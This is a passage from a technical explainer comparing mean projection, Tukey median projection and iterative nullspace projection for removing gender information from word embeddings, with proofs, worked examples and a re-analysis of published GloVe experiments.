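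Tukey median projection (TMP) works like MP but uses the difference between the two groups' Tukey medians instead of their means. In the example, the male median is (0, 0) and the female median is (1, 4), where nine of the ten female-leaning words lie. Projecting out the direction (1, 4) moves these nine words onto the ten male-leaning words, and only the outlier stays separate.

| | Distance between means | Best linear accuracy | Lowest cross-entropy loss |
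|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | 4 | 100% | approaches 0 |
| After MP | 0 | 95% | 0.693 |
| After TMP | 0.97 | 55% | 0.657 |

TMP brings accuracy close to chance, but it leaves the group means apart, so a linear predictor can beat a constant predictor's loss of 0.693. MP has the opposite result. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that neither projection is better on both measures.

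### How many errors the Tukey median guarantees

Haghighatkhah and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors of every linear classifier after TMP. Let q_F be a location with depth t_F among the female-leaning words, and q_M a location with depth t_M among the male-leaning words. After projection along q_F − q_M, every linear classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of t_F and t_M. The proof has three steps:

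1. The projection moves q_F and q_M to the same location, τ. Any half-space with τ on its boundary after projection corresponds to a half-space in the original space with both q_F and q_M on its boundary. It therefore contains at least t_F female-leaning and t_M male-leaning words.
2. A linear classifier must assign some label to τ. Suppose it is "male". Then the region that the classifier labels "male" contains a half-space with its boundary through τ, parallel to the classifier's own boundary.
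3. That half-space contains at least t_F female-leaning words, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. If it labels τ "female" instead, it gets at least t_M male-leaning words wrong.

In the 20-word example, the medians have depths 9 and 10, so the bound is nine errors. The best classifier after TMP makes exactly nine errors.

The proof works for any two locations, so it also applies to MP. The number of errors after MP is at least the depth of the shallower group mean. In the example, the female mean (0, 4) has depth 1, because a vertical boundary through it has only the outlier on its left. This explains the single error after MP. For MP to reduce accuracy, each mean must lie deep inside its own group.

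Even a very deep centre does not guarantee that accuracy falls to chance. If no two words share an embedding, some boundary through the centre has at most about half of the group on one side, so depth can't be much more than half the group's size. With two equally large groups, the bound then guarantees errors on only a quarter of all words, so accuracy can still be 75%. For example, if ten male-leaning words lie close to 0, five female-leaning words lie near −1 and another five near 1, the groups have the same centre, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 15 of the 20 words correctly. For accuracy to fall further, the groups must also be spread out in similar ways.

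### A dataset on which every single projection fails

Choosing a better direction can't solve the problem in general. Haghighatkhah and colleagues construct datasets where, whichever direction one removes, some linear classifier is still accurate. In three dimensions, for example, a third of the male-leaning words lie near each corner of a triangle on a table, and all the female-leaning words lie in a tight cluster high above its centre.

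If the projection direction is far enough from vertical, the cluster stays clear of the triangle and a classifier can separate the groups perfectly. If the direction is close to vertical, the cluster lands somewhere in the plane of the triangle. Wherever it lands, a line can separate it from at least two of the three corners. The classifier then misclassifies only the words at the remaining corner, which are a third of the male-leaning group.

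In 300 dimensions, the triangle becomes a simplex, a shape with 300 corners all equally far from one another. It occupies 299 dimensions, and the female-leaning cluster lies far away along the remaining dimension. After any single projection, a hyperplane can separate the cluster from at least 299 corners. If the smaller group has m words in d dimensions, the best classifier makes at most m/d errors, rounded up, on such a dataset after any single projection. TMP guarantees at least m/(d + 1) errors, also rounded up, so it is almost as good as any single projection can be in the worst case.

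With 7,500 words per group in 300 dimensions, 7,500/301 rounds up to 25 and 7,500/300 is exactly 25. TMP therefore guarantees at least 25 errors on every dataset of this size, and no direction forces more than 25 on the simplex. A classifier that makes 25 errors on 15,000 words is still 99.8% accurate, so no method that removes a single direction can guarantee near-chance accuracy on every dataset.

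The simplex has no isolated outliers, since each corner has 25 words. But along the line from the centre to any corner, that corner lies far to one side and the other 299 lie slightly to the other. This is the same pattern as nine words at 1 and one at −9. Removing outliers would not help, because every corner is an outlier along its own line. MP still makes the group means equal, so the attribute is perfectly hidden as measured by loss.

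### Why means remain the practical choice

Although TMP has the better worst-case guarantee, Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend MP and use only MP in their experiments, mainly because it takes less computation. Kamath notes that computing a Tukey median is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of dimensions grows. *Near-Optimal Centerpoints in Polynomial Time in the Ambient Dimension* (Dutta and Pisula, 2026) lists an exact method whose running time grows as n^(d−1). For 7,500 words in 300 dimensions, this is about 10^1158 steps, while computing the means takes a few million additions.

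Faster methods find a location that is less deep. Those that Haghighatkhah and colleagues considered guaranteed a depth of only about n/d². For 7,500 words in 300 dimensions this is less than one, and every word already has a depth of at least one, so the guarantee is worthless. Dutta and Pisula's new algorithm comes much closer to the optimum, with a depth of at least a constant times n/(d log d log log d), in a time that grows roughly as d^5.5. Ignoring the constant, this is a depth of two or three for the gender data, compared with 25 for an exact Tukey median. *Centerpoints with Few Radon Points* (da Fonseca and Dutta, 2026) achieves the same quality with fewer linear programs, the most time-consuming calculations. TMP is therefore less impractical than it was in 2022, but the depth one can guarantee at this size is still too small to be useful.

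Kamath describes alternatives that take less computation than the Tukey median, such as taking the median of each coordinate separately, or discarding points that lie far from most of the others and averaging the rest. With these methods, the error from a given share of bad data can grow with the number of dimensions. Since 2016, researchers have also had efficient methods that avoid this growth if the good data follow a normal distribution. One could project along the difference between two centres found by any of these methods, and the lower bound would still apply, with the depths of those centres in place of the depths of the medians. However, the ordinary means would generally no longer coincide, so the projection would lose its loss-based guarantee.

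The second reason for using means is that most points typically lie around the mean of their group. Ideally, the two groups have the same shape and differ only in position, like two normal distributions with the same covariance. Removing δ then makes them identical, and no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can do better than chance. Real groups of words are never this regular, but accuracy close to chance on the gender data suggests that they were regular enough that an SVM could barely tell them apart.

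A single outlier also does less harm in many word embeddings than in the 20-word example. If every vector has length 1, as is common, no two words are more than 2 apart, so replacing one word in a group of 7,500 moves the group's mean by at most 2/7,500, or about 0.0003. A larger set of unusual words could still matter. A quick check is to leave out the words farthest from each mean, recalculate δ and see whether its direction changes much. This would reveal the problem in the 20-word example, but not the one in the simplex, where all the words in a group are about equally far from its mean. Haghighatkhah and colleagues planned to test MP on artificial data whose points are not centred around the mean, to see when it fails and whether TMP does better there.

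## Why iterative nullspace projection needs many steps

Iterative nullspace projection usually reduces linear classifiers to guessing, as mean projection does, but on gendered words it takes a dozen or more projections. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies many directions in the embedding space. A simpler explanation is that each step removes a classifier's weight vector, and the direction that best predicts an attribute is usually different from the one that must be removed to hide it.

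### The algorithm and its guarantees

INLP works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings.
2. Project all embeddings along its weight vector.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings and project along its weight vector too.
4. Continue until a new classifier does no better than the majority baseline, or for a fixed number of rounds.
5. Multiply the projections together to get one matrix that works on any embedding from the same model.

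With two classes, each round removes one dimension. With k classes, the classifier has one weight vector per class, and each round projects out all of them, which removes up to k dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in the two-class case, each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones if the loss is convex and training starts from zero weights. During training, each word changes the weights by a multiple of its projected embedding, so the final weights are a weighted sum of these embeddings. The embeddings all lie in the nullspace of the earlier weight vectors, so their sum does too and is therefore perpendicular to those vectors.

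The order of the projections therefore makes no difference, and their product is also a projection. This product sends every embedding to the space where all the classifiers' scores are zero, so a later round never brings back what an earlier one removed.

A projection along w changes the distance between two words by no more than the difference between their components along w, so two words that lean equally male along w stay exactly as far apart. This bound holds for any single projection, including MP, but with INLP the changes can add up over the rounds.

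### Why Ravfogel and colleagues iterate

The argument for repeating the procedure is that several hyperplanes can each partly separate the same two groups, so removing one classifier's weight vector leaves the others usable. Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten rounds of INLP with removing ten directions derived from Bolukbasi and colleagues' word pairs. A linear classifier identified the gender labels with 54.4% accuracy after INLP and 80.7% after the word-pair method. Ravfogel's team concluded that gender has many subtle traces that people would not think of, and that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace.

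The experiment is good evidence that learned directions work better than hand-picked ones. It does not show that ten directions are necessary, because an attribute can be predictable from many directions and still be removed by projecting out one. Suppose the mean difference δ has the same component on each of 300 coordinates. Each of these 300 perpendicular directions then helps a little to predict gender, but projecting out δ makes the two means equal on all of them at once.

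### The best classifier is a poor guide to the best projection

A good classifier gives more weight to coordinates on which the groups overlap less. For two normally distributed groups with the same covariance Σ, the most accurate classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the group means. If the coordinates are uncorrelated within each group, this means dividing each coordinate of δ by that coordinate's within-group variance. A projection must also close the gap between the means on noisy coordinates, to which the classifier gives less weight.

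Suppose two equally large groups have δ = (2, 2) and within-group variances of 4 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. Dividing δ by the variances gives the weights (0.5, 2). The classifier weights the second coordinate four times as heavily as the first because it is less noisy, even though the means are equally far apart on both.

The accuracy of any weights w depends on the distance between the groups' average scores, w·δ, relative to the standard deviation of the scores within a group. For (0.5, 2), the averages are 5 apart and the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. The best cut-off is halfway between the averages, 1.12 standard deviations from each, and 86.8% of a normal distribution falls on the correct side. Using δ itself as the weights would give an accuracy of only 81.4%.

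Removing the direction (0.5, 2) leaves only the perpendicular direction, (4, −1). The removed direction is about 31 degrees from δ, so 51% of δ's length remains. Along the remaining direction, the means are 1.46 apart and the standard deviation is 1.96, so a classifier can still predict the protected attribute with 64.5% accuracy. A second round then has to remove the only dimension left.

| | Length of δ | Best accuracy | Dimensions left |
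|---|---|---|---|
| Before projection | 2.83 | 86.8% | 2 |
| After one INLP step | 1.46 | 64.5% | 1 |
| After two INLP steps | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| After one mean projection | 0 | 50% | 1 |

The weights (0.5, 2) are therefore better for classification, while (2, 2) is the better direction to project out. The two directions are the same only if Σ⁻¹δ is parallel to δ, for example if the groups are equally spread out in every direction.

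Training the classifier for longer can make its direction worse for removing the attribute. When logistic regression starts with zero weights and the intercept at the best constant prediction, its first small step moves the weights along δ. Further training turns them towards Σ⁻¹δ. In the example, accuracy rises from 81.4% to 86.8%, while the share of δ that would remain after projecting out the weight direction grows from 0% to 51%.

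Ravfogel and colleagues compared INLP with partial least squares, an established regression method that finds directions with the greatest covariance with the label. They considered it less suited to classification for that reason. With two classes, however, the direction of greatest covariance is exactly δ, so the first direction partial least squares finds is the one MP removes.

### Support vector machines depend on the outermost words

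Real embeddings are not normally distributed, and most of the INLP experiments used SVMs. When a hyperplane can separate two groups perfectly, an SVM chooses the one with the widest margin, or gap, between it and the nearest points. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that this choice depends only on each group's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all its points, like a rubber band stretched around pins. Words inside the hull don't affect the hyperplane, however many there are. If the groups overlap slightly, many inner words still have no effect.

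Suppose the female-leaning words lie in a rectangle with a first coordinate from 1 to 3 and a second from 0 to 10. The male-leaning words lie in a matching rectangle with a first coordinate from −3 to −1. Each group has words at all four corners. The widest gap is between the two facing sides, so the SVM's weight vector is (1, 0). If the words are spread evenly inside the rectangles, removing the first coordinate works well, because the groups overlap completely on the second.

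Now suppose that each group has 100 words, with one at each of its four corners and 96 in a cluster, near (2, 9) for the female-leaning words and near (−2, 1) for the male-leaning words. The corners are the same, so the SVM finds the same weight vector. After projecting along that vector, a cut-off at 5 on the second coordinate still classifies 98% of the words correctly. The mean difference is (4, 7.68), which points mostly along the coordinate that has zero weight in the SVM. Projecting along the mean difference reduces the distance between the clusters from about 9 to about 0.15, so even a modest spread within them would make them overlap.

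A lemma in *Obstructing Classification via Projection*, a 2021 paper by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, shows that projecting along a vector w ends perfect linear separation exactly when some line parallel to w passes through both classes' convex hulls. The SVM's weight vector always meets this condition because it is parallel to the shortest segment between the hulls. Projecting along it moves the two ends of that segment to the same point, which guarantees only that no linear classifier can be right about every word.

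The condition is very easy to meet, though, because the line from any female-leaning word to any male-leaning word also passes through both hulls. Projecting along the difference between a randomly chosen word from each group would therefore also end perfect separation. In the cluster example, the SVM's projection leads to four errors among 200 words.

A better aim is to choose the projection that makes the best remaining classifier perform as badly as possible. Haghighatkhah and colleagues study this problem in the 2022 journal version of the same paper. One of their performance measures is the SVM's training objective, which combines the hinge loss with a penalty on large weights. They prove that if only one attribute matters, the problem has a single local maximum, so repeated small improvements lead to the best direction. If the projection must also keep other attributes separable, there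 can be several local maxima, and the search may stop at the wrong one.

For the SVM objective, MP gives an optimal projection without any search. After MP the means are equal, so no linear classifier can get a lower convex loss than the best constant guess, and an SVM can do no better than setting its weights to zero. No projection can raise the SVM's minimum loss above that level, because zero weights are always an option.

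### The number of steps is not the number of directions

The covariance example extends to any number of dimensions. With δ = (2, 2, 2) and variances of 16, 4 and 1, the best accuracy is 87.4% before projection, 67.0% after one INLP step, 56.9% after two and 50% after three, when no dimensions remain. One mean projection also reduces accuracy to 50% but keeps two dimensions.

For groups of this kind, if the coordinates are uncorrelated and every classifier is the best possible one, INLP takes as many steps as there are distinct variances among the coordinates on which the means differ. The first weight vector is Σ⁻¹δ, the second is a combination of Σ⁻¹δ and Σ⁻²δ, and each later step adds one more power of Σ⁻¹. The mean difference disappears only when δ is a combination of the removed vectors, which requires one vector for each distinct variance.

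If all the variances are equal, INLP finishes in one step. In an embedding with 300 different variances, it could take 300 steps to remove the mean difference exactly, though accuracy would approach chance much sooner. The groups differ in only one direction in both cases, so the extra steps are due to the uneven spread of the embeddings.

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* proves a related result for a version of INLP that uses linear regression to remove numerical quantities. In the simplest case, S is the quantity to hide, N is unrelated noise, and each embedding is (S + aN, N) for a fixed number a. If a is zero, one step removes S. Otherwise, the regression recovers S by subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are (1, −a). After the first step projects out this direction, the embeddings still correlate with S, and a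 second step removes everything.

Deleting the first coordinate would have been enough for any value of a, because it leaves only N. Changing a is just a linear change of coordinates, so it preserves the linear information about S, but it can change the number of steps from one to two. When the quantity to hide has r independent parts, the same construction makes INLP remove 2r dimensions when removing r would be enough. The number of INLP steps is therefore weak evidence for Ravfogel and colleagues' claim that gender spans dozens or hundreds of directions.

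### When the classifier also uses other features

INLP's unnecessary steps are a problem partly because they can remove more than gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that INLP can also damage the features a system needs for its task, starting with the first step. They assume that some coordinates of the embeddings depend on the protected attribute, that the rest serve the task, and that the attribute's coordinates are enough to predict it perfectly. They prove that an SVM will still give weight to the task coordinates if these separate the two groups among the words nearest to the boundary, because using them widens the margin even though it doesn't improve accuracy.

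For example, let the first coordinate represent profession, with 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and let the second represent gender, with positive values for women. Female nurses are at (1, 1), female surgeons at (−1, 3), male surgeons at (−1, −1) and male nurses at (1, −3), in equal numbers. The second coordinate predicts gender perfectly, while profession alone does not help predict it. If the classifier uses only the gender coordinate, the nearest people are 1 away from the boundary. If it weights both coordinates equally, they are 1.41 away, so the SVM uses the weights (1, 1).

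Projecting along (1, 1) mixes the two features. On the profession coordinate, female nurses move to 0, male nurses to 2, female surgeons to −2, and male surgeons to 0. A classifier that used only this coordinate treated men and women alike before the projection, but now gives them different scores within the same profession. Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections can't undo this mixing. They also show that the vectors generally get shorter with each step, so enough steps can destroy all the information in them.

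MP avoids the problem in this example. The women's mean is (0, 2) and the men's is (0, −2), so MP removes the gender coordinate and leaves profession unchanged. When gender and profession are correlated, however, MP also removes part of the profession signal. If 80% of the women were nurses and 80% of the men were surgeons, δ would be (1.2, 2.8). This direction is 23 degrees away from the gender axis, compared with 45 degrees for the SVM's.

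To test their theory, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the protected attribute. They trained each one on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, so using the attribute could not improve its predictions. Ideally, removing the attribute should not change the classifier's predictions. They varied how often the task label and the attribute agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards, and applied INLP while keeping the classifier fixed.

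In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words and the attribute to remove was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher. When the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the attribute was the presence of negation words such as *never*, and accuracy fell to chance at every level except 50% agreement. On two Twitter datasets, where the attributes were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation.

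Stopping early did not solve the problem. At 80% agreement in the artificial dataset, task accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before INLP.

These results also cast doubt on amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a property from a model's embeddings and treat a drop in performance as evidence that the model was using that property. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, performance dropped even though the classifier had not used the property.

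The test is harsher than INLP's recommended use in one respect. Ravfogel and colleagues retrain a network's final layer after the projection, which lets it adapt to the changed embeddings, whereas Kumar and colleagues kept that layer fixed in these experiments. Retraining can't recover task information that the projections destroyed, but it can correct for features that they only moved.

### The case for INLP

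INLP works with any linear classifier and any loss function, so users can choose the kind of classifier they want to defeat. It does not assume that the difference between two groups lies in their means. Each round also directly tests how well a newly trained classifier still predicts the attribute. MP does not include this test, but users can easily train a classifier afterwards to check.

Both advantages are smaller than they seem if the classifier minimises a convex loss, because zero weights already minimise that loss once the group means are equal. In the earlier 20-word example with one outlier, an SVM's first weight vector is parallel to δ, so the first INLP step is identical to MP. A second SVM would then have zero weights, and INLP would stop even though another linear rule still classifies 95% of the words correctly. To go further, INLP would need a classifier that directly minimises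 the number of errors, which is much harder to train.

Researchers still use INLP. In *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) applied it to CLIP and similar models, which place images and text in a shared embedding space. When they searched for "Indian person" in a set of faces balanced across India's 28 states and eight union territories, faces from a few states, such as Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu, dominated the results. They trained classifiers to recognise the region from the image embeddings, then removed the directions of the classifiers' weights from the embeddings. Average similarity to the search phrase then varied about 37% less between states, while accuracy on standard image benchmarks fell by less than 1.5% on average.

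The small loss of accuracy is not evidence about INLP alone, because INLP was combined with two other adjustments, one to limit the strength of the projection and one to restore similarity to the original concepts. With 36 regions, MP would need to remove at most 35 directions to make all the regional means equal.

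## One mean projection against 35 iterations on gendered words

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the INLP paper's word-embedding experiments with both INLP and mean projection, keeping the same GloVe vectors, word groups, random seeds and 35 rounds of INLP. Their INLP results nearly matched the published ones, so they reprinted the originals for most tests. GloVe dates from 2014 and gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in, so the comparison covers an older kind of embedding than those inside current language models.

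### Steps to chance accuracy

Before any projection, a linear SVM sorted the gendered words perfectly. Afterwards it did little better than guessing:

| Groups | Chance | After MP | After INLP | INLP rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine, masculine, neutral | 33.3% | 34.18% | 34.9% | 12 |
| Feminine, masculine | 50% | 50.6% | 50.51% | 14 |

With three groups, accuracy was still 39.9% after six rounds of INLP. Once INLP had reached chance, the remaining rounds changed little. (The study's summary table gives 34.14% for MP, but its detailed results give 34.18%.)

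The differences between MP and INLP in the table are too small to matter. The test set has 6,750 words in three groups, or 4,500 without the neutral ones. On sets of this size, the accuracy of random guessing typically differs from chance by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points. Both MP results are within one and a half times that margin of chance, so MP meets the study's accuracy-based definition of linear guarding.

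Counting rounds can also understate how many directions INLP removes. With three groups, 12 rounds can remove up to 36 directions, three per round, while MP removes two. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues count INLP's directions this way in their experiments. With two groups, INLP removes 14 directions and MP removes one.

However, MP's accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look. When the group means are equal, the SVM's best weights are zero, so it gives every word the same label. Its accuracy is then the share of test words with that label, which a random split rarely makes exactly a third or a half. The 34.18% and 50.6% may just be such shares. An accurate linear rule could still exist, as in the earlier 20-word example, so tests for gender that don't involve training a classifier on the labels would be useful too.

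### Clusters of male and female words

Gonen and Goldberg introduced several such tests in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) because they doubted that earlier methods had removed much bias. They took an embedding treated with Bolukbasi and colleagues' hard debiasing and excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother*. From the rest, they picked the 500 words that had leaned most towards *he* before debiasing and the 500 that had leaned most towards *she*. They then divided these words into two clusters without using the gender labels, by applying k-means, which assigns each point to the cluster with the nearest centre. The clusters matched the labels for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

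The INLP and MP papers ran the same test on the 2,000 most male-leaning and 2,000 most female-leaning words. They scored it with the V-measure, which is 100% if the clusters coincide with the two groups and 0% if cluster and group are unrelated. The V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity, which is high if each cluster contains words from only one group, and completeness, which is high if each group's words all end up in the same cluster.

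Ravfogel and colleagues reported a V-measure of 100% before projection and 0.31% after INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained 0.67% with INLP and 0.53% with MP. If the two clusters are about equal in size, these last two scores mean that roughly 55% of the words fall in the cluster that matches their gender after INLP, and roughly 54% after MP. With 4,000 words, both are somewhat more than chance would produce. MP equalises the means of the full groups, but the means of their most extreme members can still differ a little.

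Two k-means clusters meet at a flat boundary halfway between their centres, so dividing words this way is a linear rule. The low scores show that the most obvious division of the projected words has almost nothing to do with gender. Hard debiasing clearly failed this test. A less obvious linear rule could still separate the words by gender, since k-means finds only one way to divide them.

### Bias by neighbours

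Gonen and Goldberg's other main test looks at each word's nearest neighbors. After hard debiasing, *nurse* is no closer to *she* than to *he*, but it's still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, which carry the same stereotype. A system that has learned from past CVs to prefer male applicants could use these words to do so, without using a pronoun. Gonen and Goldberg considered this a more realistic route to discrimination than the analogies that had made word embeddings notorious.

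Their measure, bias-by-neighbour, is the share of a word's nearest neighbours that leaned male (or female) in the original embedding. They calculated it for each occupation on Bolukbasi and colleagues' list and correlated it with the occupation's original lean along *he* − *she*. A correlation near zero would mean that an occupation's original lean no longer helps predict which way its neighbours leaned. Hard debiasing reduced the correlation only from 0.747 to 0.606.

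For the GloVe vectors and 100 neighbours per occupation, Haghighatkhah and colleagues give scores of 85.2% before projection, 74.5% after MP and 73.4% after INLP. These are probably correlations, although they describe them as percentages of male-leaning neighbours, for which 50% would be ideal. Ravfogel and colleagues had published the first and last figures as correlations, 0.852 and 0.734, and *Shielded Representations* (2023), which uses the same vectors and word groups, also treats the scores as correlations. If so, the ideal value is zero, and both methods are much further from it than the percentages suggest. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in an occupation's surroundings that its original lean accounts for: 73% before projection, 56% after MP and 54% after INLP.

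Neither method was likely to do well here. A projection doesn't change the distance between words that lean equally towards one gender, so it can't separate *nurse* from an equally female-leaning *receptionist*. Male-leaning words can move closer to *nurse* and displace some of its old neighbours, but most words that were close for other reasons stay close. Ravfogel and colleagues add that the measure labels neighbours by their original lean. If *chemist* is surrounded by other scientific occupations that used to lean male, the measure counts it as male even if none of them still does.

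A much lower score therefore requires breaking up groups of related words, which conflicts with the aim of leaving the rest of the space unchanged. *Shielded Representations* lowered the correlation to 0.598 by repeatedly projecting along directions taken from a classifier's gradients, but the paper acknowledges that some bias by neighbours remains.

### Changes around ordinary words and first names

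Ravfogel and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words before and after INLP to see what else the projections change. Haghighatkhah and colleagues added the neighbours after MP. They counted 8 changes among the 120 neighbours after MP and 43 after INLP. Four of MP's changes are at the gendered words *becky*, *chloe* and *himself*. Others are trivial, such as *melody* replacing *guitar* as a neighbour of *chord*.

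Many of INLP's changes are also harmless. The neighbours of *couch* are *sofa*, *sitting* and *bed* before INLP and *sofa*, *couches* and *loveseat* afterwards, which is arguably an improvement. But *datejust*, a model of watch, replaces *eternal* as a neighbour of *perpetual*, and two misspellings of *initial* replace its neighbours *prior* and *following*. None of these changes has an obvious connection with gender.

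For first names, one would expect larger changes. Of 66 neighbours of 22 names, MP replaced 24 and INLP 56. Some examples:

| Name | Original neighbours | After MP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| emma | emily, lucy, sarah | emily, watson, sarah | grint, frain, watson |
| john | james, william, paul | james, william, mary | deere, scatman, betjeman |
| isabella | sophia, josephine, isabel | isabel, josephine, henry | rossellini, beeton, ferdinand |
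| robert | richard, william, james | richard, william, james | pattinson, mccammon, blacksportsonline |
| ariel | sharon, alexis, hanna | israel, israeli, gaza | peterpan, mermaid, cinderella |

Of the 24 new neighbours after MP, 14 are other first names, including five of the opposite gender. After INLP, 46 of the 56 new neighbours are not normally spelled first names.

Ravfogel and colleagues noted that INLP had moved first names towards surnames, which have no gender, and called this an interesting tendency. Haghighatkhah and colleagues see it as a sign that INLP disturbs the space more than necessary. The second interpretation fits the geometry better. If a method removed only gender from *robert*, then *richard* and *william*, which lean male to a similar degree, should stay about as close as before, and a few female names should join them. This is roughly what happens to *john* after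 MP, when *mary* replaces *paul* among its neighbours. After INLP, *robert* is close to the surnames of people called Robert but no longer to other first names, so it has lost part of what it had in common with them.

A possible reason is that INLP's classifiers also had to distinguish gendered words from neutral ones. First names are common among words that lean strongly towards *he* or *she* and presumably rarer among neutral words, so information about whether a word is a first name would help with that task. Each round could then remove a little of that information. MP with three groups also removes the average difference between gendered and neutral words, but only once.

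### Two scores that favoured INLP

The 35 rounds of INLP seemed to do better than MP on two measures. The first is SimLex-999, a list of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Researchers rank the pairs by their cosine similarity in the embedding and correlate this ranking with the ranking by human ratings. A higher correlation means that the embedding matches human judgement more closely. Three other tests, two from WordSim-353 and one called MTurk-771, work the same way, though some use ratings of how related the words are rather than how similar.

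| Test | Original | After MP | After 35 rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WordSim-353, similarity | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.799 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness | 0.599 | 0.589 | 0.698 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.728 |

MP's SimLex score is 0.385 in the study's detailed results; the summary table lists 0.373, which is the score before projection. MP hardly changes any of the four scores, which is desirable in a method meant to remove a single attribute. INLP improves all four by 0.044 to 0.116.

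An improvement is puzzling because a projection can only discard information. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that many words have a large gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity, so removing it would bring the embedding closer to human judgement. If so, the small improvement after MP would suggest that one projection leaves most of this component behind, and the extra rounds would be useful. Haghighatkhah and colleagues checked the SimLex pairs by hand and found only 62 with an explicitly gendered word. This count doesn't show whether the explanation is right, since words with no explicit gender could also have a large gender component.

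The second measure is the word association test WEAT. WEAT 6 uses eight career words, such as *salary* and *executive*, eight family words, such as *wedding* and *cousins*, and sets of male and female names. For each career or family word, the test takes the average cosine similarity to the male names and subtracts the average similarity to the female names. The score compares these differences for the career words and the family words. It is positive if career words are closer to male names, negative if family words are, and zero if there is no difference. WEAT 7 does the same for mathematics and the arts, and WEAT 8 for science and the arts.

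| | WEAT 6 (career/family) | WEAT 7 (maths/arts) | WEAT 8 (science/arts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.738 | 0.584 | 0.467 |
| After 1 round of INLP | 0.278 | 0.347 | 0.203 |
| After MP | 0.173 | 0.191 | 0.110 |
| After 35 rounds of INLP | 0.008 | 0.084 | −0.310 |

MP removes between two thirds and three quarters of each association, which is more than one round of INLP removes. The full 35 rounds remove almost all of the first association and most of the second, but they reverse the third, so that science words end up closer to the female names. Ravfogel and colleagues published only p-values for these tests, all non-significant, so their paper did not show the reversal.

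### The random-projection control

INLP's apparent advantage could have two causes. The later rounds might remove subtle traces of gender that MP misses, or the scores might change when an embedding loses several dozen dimensions of any kind. To tell these apart, Haghighatkhah and colleagues replaced some or all of INLP's rounds with projections along random directions. They did this 500 times for each of three combinations and measured SimLex:

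| Projections | Mean SimLex score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 35 random | 0.447 | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| MP, then 34 random | 0.478 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random | 0.486 | 0.47 to 0.50 |

Random projections alone, which use no gender labels, produce nearly two thirds of INLP's improvement over the original 0.373. MP followed by random projections produces about 90% of it, and INLP's 0.489 lies within the range of those runs. The researchers conclude that the improvement comes from reducing dimensions in general. This is slightly too strong, because 0.489 is well above the range for random projections alone, so removing gender apparently contributes something too. But one mean projection is enough for that contribution, so there is little reason to think the later rounds of INLP remove more gender information.

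The researchers weighted the random directions by how much the embeddings vary along each principal component, so each draw favoured the directions in which words differ most. This may explain how discarding information can help. Suppose that *couch* is at (9, 1), *sofa* at (2, 1) and *invoice* at (9, −1), and that only the second coordinate reflects meaning. The cosine similarity of *couch* to *invoice* is 0.98, higher than its 0.94 to *sofa*, because the large first coordinate dominates. Without that coordinate, the similarity is 1 to *sofa* and −1 to *invoice*. If GloVe has strong directions that matter little for human judgements of similarity, removing some of them would raise the SimLex score, whether a random draw or a gender classifier picked them.

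INLP may have removed more directions than the control. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their classifiers on three groups, so 35 rounds of INLP could have removed up to 105 directions, compared with 35 or 36 in the control. This would make the SimLex result more striking, since the control got close to INLP's score after removing only about a third as many.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also point out that INLP's SimLex score rises mainly between rounds 8 and 14, when a classifier can barely detect gender any more. This timing is weaker evidence than the random projections, because accuracy with two groups reached 50.51% only at round 14, so the last traces of linearly readable gender disappeared while the score was rising.

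The control is less conclusive for WEAT. MP followed by 34 random projections gives the same average score as INLP on WEAT 6. On WEAT 8 its average is close to zero, which is better than INLP's −0.310, but on WEAT 7 it is slightly above INLP's 0.084. The study gives no intervals for these scores and shows the spread of the 500 runs only in plots. Random projections slightly increase most WEAT scores when applied to the original embedding. They reduce the associations only after MP or some rounds of INLP have removed the main gender direction.

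INLP's WEAT scores are erratic. They fall to about MP's level within two to four rounds, rise again, and drop sharply between rounds 20 and 25, well after linear classifiers have stopped detecting gender. A method that steadily found subtler traces of gender would probably not produce this pattern. Round 35 also seems an arbitrary place to stop, because by then the score for science and the arts has passed zero and the bias has reversed.

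The test itself may be partly responsible, because with eight words in a set, a shift in one or two can move the whole score. Haghighatkhah and colleagues cite 2019 work by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, who got statistically significant WEAT results in opposite directions by choosing different attribute words, although they used only one such word at a time. So neither the difference on WEAT 7 (0.191 after MP and 0.084 after INLP) nor the close match on WEAT 6 is good evidence about whether INLP removes more gender. A small neural network also recovered gender slightly less often after MP than after 35 rounds of INLP, which counts against the idea of subtler traces.

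### Other experiments on the same words

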